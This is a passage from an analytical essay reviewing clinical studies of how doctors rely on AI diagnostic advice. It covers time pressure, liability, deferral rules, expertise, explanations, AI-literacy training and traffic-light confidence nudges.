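Urgent cases often combine high stakes with a shortage of time, which has its own effects. *The PERFORM Study* compared residents in obstetrics and gynaecology with language models on clinical scenarios. A time limit cut the residents' accuracy from 73.2% to 49.6%. The models' accuracy fell from 76.9% to 67.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. The residents were not taking advice from the models, so the study did not measure reliance. However, the models' lead grew from about 4 percentage points to about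 18 under the time limit, which suggests that following a tool more often under a deadline can be sensible.

A deadline also leaves less time for the outside checking that seems to have helped Kim's lay readers when they saw a hedge. Disagreeing with a tool takes time too. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that explanations led health professionals to think longer about a decision when they disagreed with the tool. A doctor with thirty seconds may have to follow or ignore a hedged recommendation without checking it, even though the hedge is a reason to check.

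In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, people solving logic puzzles used various kinds of AI assistance differently when they had to hurry. Some kinds helped more under time pressure than without it, and a person's tendency to overrely on the AI was a key predictor of their behaviour. Wording that works in an unhurried experiment may therefore work differently in an emergency department, but puzzles are weak evidence of how. The doctors in Festor's study had no time limit, and the researchers concede that their simulated ward couldn't reproduce the competing demands of a real one.

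### The clinician's own legal risk

A clinician who overrides a tool also takes a personal risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study of mock juries led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. In one simulated case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

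When an AI tool had flagged the abnormality, jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time in the first case and 78.7% in the second. They did so less often when the tool had agreed with the radiologist, though Bettelheim does not report by how much. Fewer jurors sided with the plaintiff when they learned the tool's error rate.

The treatment threshold can include such a risk to the clinician. With H = 1 and B = 4, she should treat when the chance of disease is above 20%. Suppose that missing a disease the tool had flagged would also harm her by 5 units through legal trouble. Her threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 4 + 5), or 10%, so a patient with a 15% chance of a clot now gets anticoagulants, even though the harms and benefits to the patient are the same. Bernstein worries about defensive medicine of this kind, in which doctors order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves. His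 study used jurors, and their judgments can't show whether doctors would change their behaviour, only how people might judge a doctor.

The jurors' response to the error rate suggests that stating uncertainty can affect the legal stakes as well as the clinical decision. Seeing the figure may have reminded them that a tool can be wrong.

A hedge on the flag itself could have a similar effect. If the record reads "possible bleed, 30%", a radiologist who disagrees has a documented reason, whereas "bleed detected" makes her look as if she ignored a warning. The same hedge might count against her if she followed the tool's advice and it was wrong. By Bettelheim's account, the mock juries received information about the tool's error rate but did not compare differently worded flags.

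Doctors' organisations fear that doctors could be held liable whether they follow a tool's advice or reject it. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, quotes Medical Protection, a British non-profit that defends clinicians, on both risks. A doctor who rejects appropriate advice may be accused of negligence if the patient does badly, and one who follows inappropriate advice may become the "liability sink" for the tool's mistake. Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than the AI's vendor, the hospital system or the regulator.

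In November 2026 the American Medical Association adopted a policy to seek laws protecting physicians who decline a tool's recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. In the example above, complete protection would remove the 5 units and return the clinician's threshold to 20%. Bernstein's team found that double-checking the AI's results could also reduce a doctor's risk, if she has time.

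### Tools that defer when the risk is high

The stakes could also determine whether a tool makes a recommendation at all. *CURE-AI* proposes that software multiply its uncertainty by a score for clinical risk and leave the decision to a human when the product exceeds a safety limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and the tool's uncertainty is 20%. With a risk score of 2 for a minor triage decision, the product is 0.4 and the tool makes its recommendation. With a score of 8 for cancer surgery, the product is 1.6 and the tool defers. Hospitals would set the limits for each department, and an experienced specialist might have a higher limit than a resident.

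The framework's example of this is an invented patient with diabetes and worsening kidney function. The tool has all the test results it requested, but a wrong insulin dose could cause dangerously low blood sugar, so the tool presents the evidence and leaves the dose to the clinician.

This rule ignores the treatment threshold. Suppose two patients may have the same disease, face the same possible harm, and should be treated if their chance of disease is above 20%. The tool puts that chance between 80% and 100% for the first patient and between 15% and 35% for the second. The rule treats them alike because the tool's uncertainty and the risk are the same. But the first patient should be treated wherever the true figure lies in the range, while the second should be treated only if it is above 20%. A tool that compared the range with the threshold could show a warning only for the second patient.

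*CURE-AI* is an untested proposal, as its designers acknowledge. They say they would revise it if clinicians using it did not order fewer inappropriate tests or breach protocol less often, but neither outcome would test the rule about risk.

*CURE-AI*'s rule that a tool should defer to the clinician in some decisions needs its own test, because a tool that defers gives evidence instead of a recommendation and leaves more of the reasoning to the clinician. Doctors in Sivaraman's study made worse choices in complex sepsis when they received less prescriptive advice, and *CURE-AI* would have the tool defer in decisions of that kind.

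## Do clinical experience and training in AI protect against confident errors?

When a tool is wrong but sounds sure, or defers and leaves the decision open, its wording gives the clinician little help in finding the right answer. Clinical training and experience might help, because they teach her about conditions such as blood clots, so she may notice that the advice doesn't fit the patient. Instruction in AI might also help, by teaching her how the tool fails and how to check what it writes. A senior consultant may have extensive clinical experience but no instruction in AI.

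### Experts follow less advice, including good advice

Researchers have studied expertise more than any other influence on how clinicians use AI. It features in 34 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, although some studies defined experts by years of practice and others by specialty or level of training. Of the ten studies that tested whether expertise affected what clinicians did with AI advice, five found that experts followed it less often than non-experts, and five found no clear relation.

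Two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. In one of them, the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists still accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses.

Experts who follow wrong advice less often don't necessarily recognise that it is wrong, because they may follow all advice less often. Suppose a tool gives correct advice for 80 of 100 patients with a suspected clot, and its mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's.

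| | New doctor | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 60 | 85 |
| Doctor wrong, tool right | 32 | 12 |
| Doctor right, tool wrong | 12 | 17 |
| Right if she always follows the tool | 80 | 80 |

If the specialist rejects every recommendation that contradicts her, she avoids 17 mistakes but leaves 12 of her own uncorrected. She gets 85 answers right, five more than if she had always followed the tool. The new doctor would get 20 fewer right by rejecting such recommendations than by following them. To get more than 85 right, the specialist must distinguish some of the 12 good corrections from the 17 bad ones, and general caution doesn't help her do that.

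Jackson and colleagues see signs that clinicians' trust is naturally appropriate at the group level, because experts have the least to gain from the tool and trust it least. Their counts give this some support. Six studies found that AI improved non-experts' performance more, two found that it improved experts' more, and nine found similar gains. But the argument depends on experts being better than non-experts at the task.

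The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is better evidence that experience helps against wrong advice in particular. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. The three groups started from almost the same accuracy, so the most experienced radiologists seem to have been better at resisting errors. Even so, they misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, and with only 27 radiologists in the experiment, the differences between the three groups are rough estimates.

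### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Experience can also make doctors more self-reliant without making them more accurate. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) tested 223 dermatologists with 0 to 50 years of experience (15.5 on average). They recruited most of them through a single email to members of a German professional association.

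Each participant rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw an AI system's rating and could move the slider. The researchers told participants that the AI was 80% accurate and had it misclassify 5 of the 24 lesions. Its ratings varied at random between 15 and 25 points from one end of the scale, as in "83% malignant". They looked like statements of confidence but were unrelated to whether the AI was right, so every error looked fairly confident.

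| | Doctor wrong at first, AI right | Doctor right at first, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,384 | 569 |
| Right in the end | 139 (10.0%) | 487 (85.6%) |
| Wrong in the end | 1,245 (90.0%) | 82 (14.4%) |

The dermatologists changed 82 correct answers to wrong ones by following wrong advice, but kept 1,245 wrong answers when the AI was right. Their accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%. It would have reached 79% if they had always adopted the AI's classification, so underreliance reduced accuracy far more than overreliance did.

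They also gave up right answers slightly more often than wrong ones (14.4% compared with 10.0%). This may be because the scoring counted every rating between 41 and 60 as wrong, rather than because bad advice was more persuasive. Suppose a lesion is malignant and a doctor always moves a fifth of the way towards the advice. If she starts at 65 and the AI wrongly says 20, she drops to 56 and loses a right answer. If she starts at 35 and the AI rightly says 80, she rises to 44 and is still wrong. Both moves are 9 points, but only the harmful one changes her score. When Küper and colleagues measured weight of advice instead, right advice had slightly more influence than wrong advice, although both averaged only about 0.1.

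More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and relied on it less. A rough calculation from the published coefficients suggests that 20 more years of practice, by lowering trust, reduced relative AI reliance by about two percentage points and raised relative self-reliance by about the same amount. But years of experience did not correlate significantly with accuracy, either before or after the advice. Dermatologists with more than five years of experience gained 1.1 points from the AI and the others gained 0.7, a difference that could be due to chance.

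On this task, the experienced doctors' extra caution didn't reflect greater skill, which counts against the idea that experts' lower trust is naturally appropriate. But the doctors had only an image to judge from, and experience may be more useful when they can examine the patient. Trust was also a weak predictor of behaviour. Küper and colleagues report that it explained 24% of the variation in relative AI reliance, but the figure calculated from their test statistics is about 6%.

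### Errors with a fluent explanation

The AI in that experiment gave its rating without reasons. A language model can give a plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis, which may make the diagnosis seem more certain. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested how such explanations affect lay people and clinicians.

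The researchers asked 623 members of the public to decide whether each of 12 skin lesions was a melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI system classified 10 of the 12 correctly. Participants saw its prediction in one of four forms, and the table shows how each form changed their accuracy in percentage points.

| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
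| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations would improve accuracy, compared with showing only a prediction and confidence figure, as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, so following it more helped overall.

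The explanations rarely described features that weren't there, but they often applied vague criteria to unclear features. For example, when the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, the reason it gave was that the mole's two halves did not match. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have made it sound more confident. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of a confident tone.

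The researchers gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, in which they had to name up to three possible diagnoses from an image alone. The AI was right about four times in five. Without its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI raised that by 21.5 percentage points, and its wrong predictions had almost no effect on accuracy, whichever form they took. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, calls expertise a "firewall".

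This conclusion is much less certain because the physicians' accuracy was low, so they had few right answers to lose. Lay people who read written explanations lost about 30% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. If physicians had lost the same share, their accuracy would have fallen by only three or four percentage points, a drop that could easily go undetected in a study of this size.

Accuracy also can't reveal a switch from one wrong diagnosis to another. Suppose a patient has a Lyme disease rash and the doctor first writes "eczema". The AI then wrongly suggests pityriasis rosea, and the doctor changes her answer to match. She has followed wrong advice, but her score is zero both times.

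Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classified participants who gave right answers only when the AI was right as "deferential", which was 6.7 percentage points more common among students than among physicians. But this classification depends partly on skill. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still have a 78% chance of getting two cases wrong where the AI was also wrong. The students may have been classified as deferential more often partly because they knew less dermatology.

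In Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says the groups differ because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the explanation against their training, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible for tasks that clinicians know well, but in this experiment few physicians had the right diagnosis in mind before they saw the AI's.

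There is better evidence that explanations helped physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between physicians' confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without the AI. Expertise may also affect whether clinicians can use information about a tool's uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI's advice had low certainty. Calisto's tool, which adapted its tone to novices and experts, was based on a similar idea.

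### Advice before or after the first judgement

If a clinician catches errors by comparing the advice with her own diagnosis, she may do better to form that diagnosis first. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants either to decide before seeing the AI's advice or to see it from the start. The second group later reconsidered each case with the advice hidden, so everyone made two decisions.

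Seeing the advice first raised the share of deferential participants in most conditions. The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, when the advice came with written explanations. That amounts to only about four people, because dividing 153 physicians among four displays and two orders leaves about 19 in each group. The "deferential" label has the same weakness here as in the comparison with students.

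Whether physicians saw the advice first made no clear difference to their final accuracy. Their results differed by two points, with a confidence interval from 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other. Jackson and colleagues found one study of order, in which clinicians performed better when they saw the advice first.

These results are compatible, because deference improves accuracy when the tool is much better than the person using it. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time has few correct judgments to lose by deferring to an AI that is right 79% of the time. A specialist who is more accurate than her tool has more reason to decide before seeing its recommendation.

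Deciding first may also make clinicians less willing to change their answers. Küper's dermatologists always rated the lesion before they saw the AI's rating, and they then rejected nine out of ten useful corrections. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much the order contributed. Requiring doctors to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the tool's recommendation might reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, much as hedging every recommendation could.

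Zewe describes a possible compromise in which the clinician gives her hypothesis first and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. This would prompt her to widen her search instead of telling her she was wrong. But it would take time, and it resembles the lists of diagnoses that gave radiologists no clear benefit in Spitzer's experiment.

### Twenty hours of instruction about AI

Clinical knowledge varied in all of these experiments, but none tested doctors who had studied the tools. A team led from Lahore University of Management Sciences tested such doctors in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

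The 44 participants were registered physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the trial, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional sources.

Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of them. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

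| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups. If the groups did equally well on those three patients, the whole gap came from the other three, for whom first-choice accuracy would have been about 62% with the flawed advice and 90% with the original advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop in accuracy was probably larger among those who read the flawed recommendations.

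Twenty hours of instruction didn't make these physicians immune to wrong advice. But the trial can't show how much the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Untrained physicians might have scored about the same with the flawed advice, or far worse.

The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Physicians in the comparison group could consult good advice on all six patients, which would have corrected some of their own mistakes. Part of the 14-point gap may therefore come from help that the other group didn't receive, rather than from automation bias, which is the trial report's explanation.

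The trial also does not show how trained doctors would respond when errors are rare. A physician who finds a serious mistake in one recommendation may read the next ones more carefully. Half of the recommendations in this group were wrong, so the physicians had many chances to become suspicious, but they might have no such warning if only one in fifty were wrong.

A course like this gives a doctor general reasons to be careful, but it doesn't show her which of six recommendations is wrong. A notice that a tool is "82% accurate" has the same limitation. She could check every recommendation thoroughly, but 75 minutes for six patients leaves 12.5 minutes for each, including the time she needs to write up her reasoning.

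### A traffic light for each recommendation

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the same team (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested a nudge that could signal particular errors. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. The team randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to work with or without this nudge. All the physicians evaluated six patient descriptions and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

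The control group saw only the recommendations. The nudge group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard test), to set realistic expectations. Each recommendation they saw also carried a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The researchers produced these by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families.

The confidence stated in the nudge therefore came from three other tools rather than from ChatGPT, which made it closer to a second opinion. This may be an advantage, since language models' stated confidence is often high even when their answers are wrong.

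Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had training in AI, so the nudge seems to have had a benefit beyond that of the training. This gain is not directly comparable with the 14-point loss in the earlier trial, because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The earlier trial also compared flawed advice with sound advice, while everyone in the second trial received some of each.

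The 7.6-point gain is an average over correct and flawed recommendations, so we can't tell from it whether physicians became more selective. If the nudge didn't change scores for the correct recommendations, scores for the flawed ones rose by about 15 points. But a red or amber light on a correct recommendation could have led physicians to reject it, in which case the nudge did some harm and its benefit on flawed recommendations was larger. Green lights may instead have produced part of the gain by encouraging physicians to accept correct recommendations.

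The trial also tested both cues together. In Behzad's income experiment, telling people the AI's overall accuracy barely helped them, while figures that varied from case to case helped more. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect here too, but only a trial that showed each cue separately could confirm this.

The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice after it had answered, which may have made them unusually easy for other models to catch. When a language model makes its own mistake, other models may make the same one. For example, if ChatGPT misses a clot and two of the three rating models also miss it, those two might rate the advice 90% and 85% accurate while the third rates it 20%, for an average of 65%. If all three miss it, the doctor sees a high rating and probably a green light, which gives her more reason to accept the error than if she had seen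 no light. A course in AI literacy gives her no obvious way to tell that the rating is wrong.

### Teaching clinicians to interpret doubt

No trial seems to have taught clinicians what a tool's hedges or percentages mean and then measured whether they relied on it more appropriately. The closest studies are about general knowledge of AI. In one that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, an educational intervention did not change clinicians' trust in AI. In two others, knowledge of AI either had no effect on clinicians' performance or made it worse.

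Medical schools have begun to teach students about AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with an AI chatbot. The students had not started their clinical placements, so the pilot can't show how practising clinicians would respond.

Feedback might work better than a lecture. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, lay people learned what a system's wording meant after about 20 rounds in which they could see the results. None of the 45 studies in Jackson's review gave clinicians feedback on their performance. Küper's dermatologists received a list of the AI's right and wrong classifications, but only after the last image, too late to affect their decisions.

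For feedback to help, clinicians may need to hear directly that the advice was wrong, since the physicians in Vinas's experiments learned every patient's outcome and still believed the false labels. Clinicians may also need a record of their own decisions, because the physicians in Prinster's study were not always aware of what had influenced them. Such a record could show each clinician's relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

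These figures need many cases to be reliable for one person. In Küper's experiment, each dermatologist saw an average of 2.6 cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong. If she kept her answer in two out of three such cases, her relative self-reliance would be 67%, and one different decision would make it 100% or 33%. To estimate a true rate of 85% to within about 10 percentage points, she would need about 50 such cases, or roughly 460 images if such cases were equally common. A radiologist who reads screening mammograms could read that many in a few weeks, but a doctor who sees a suspected clot twice a week would need more than four years.
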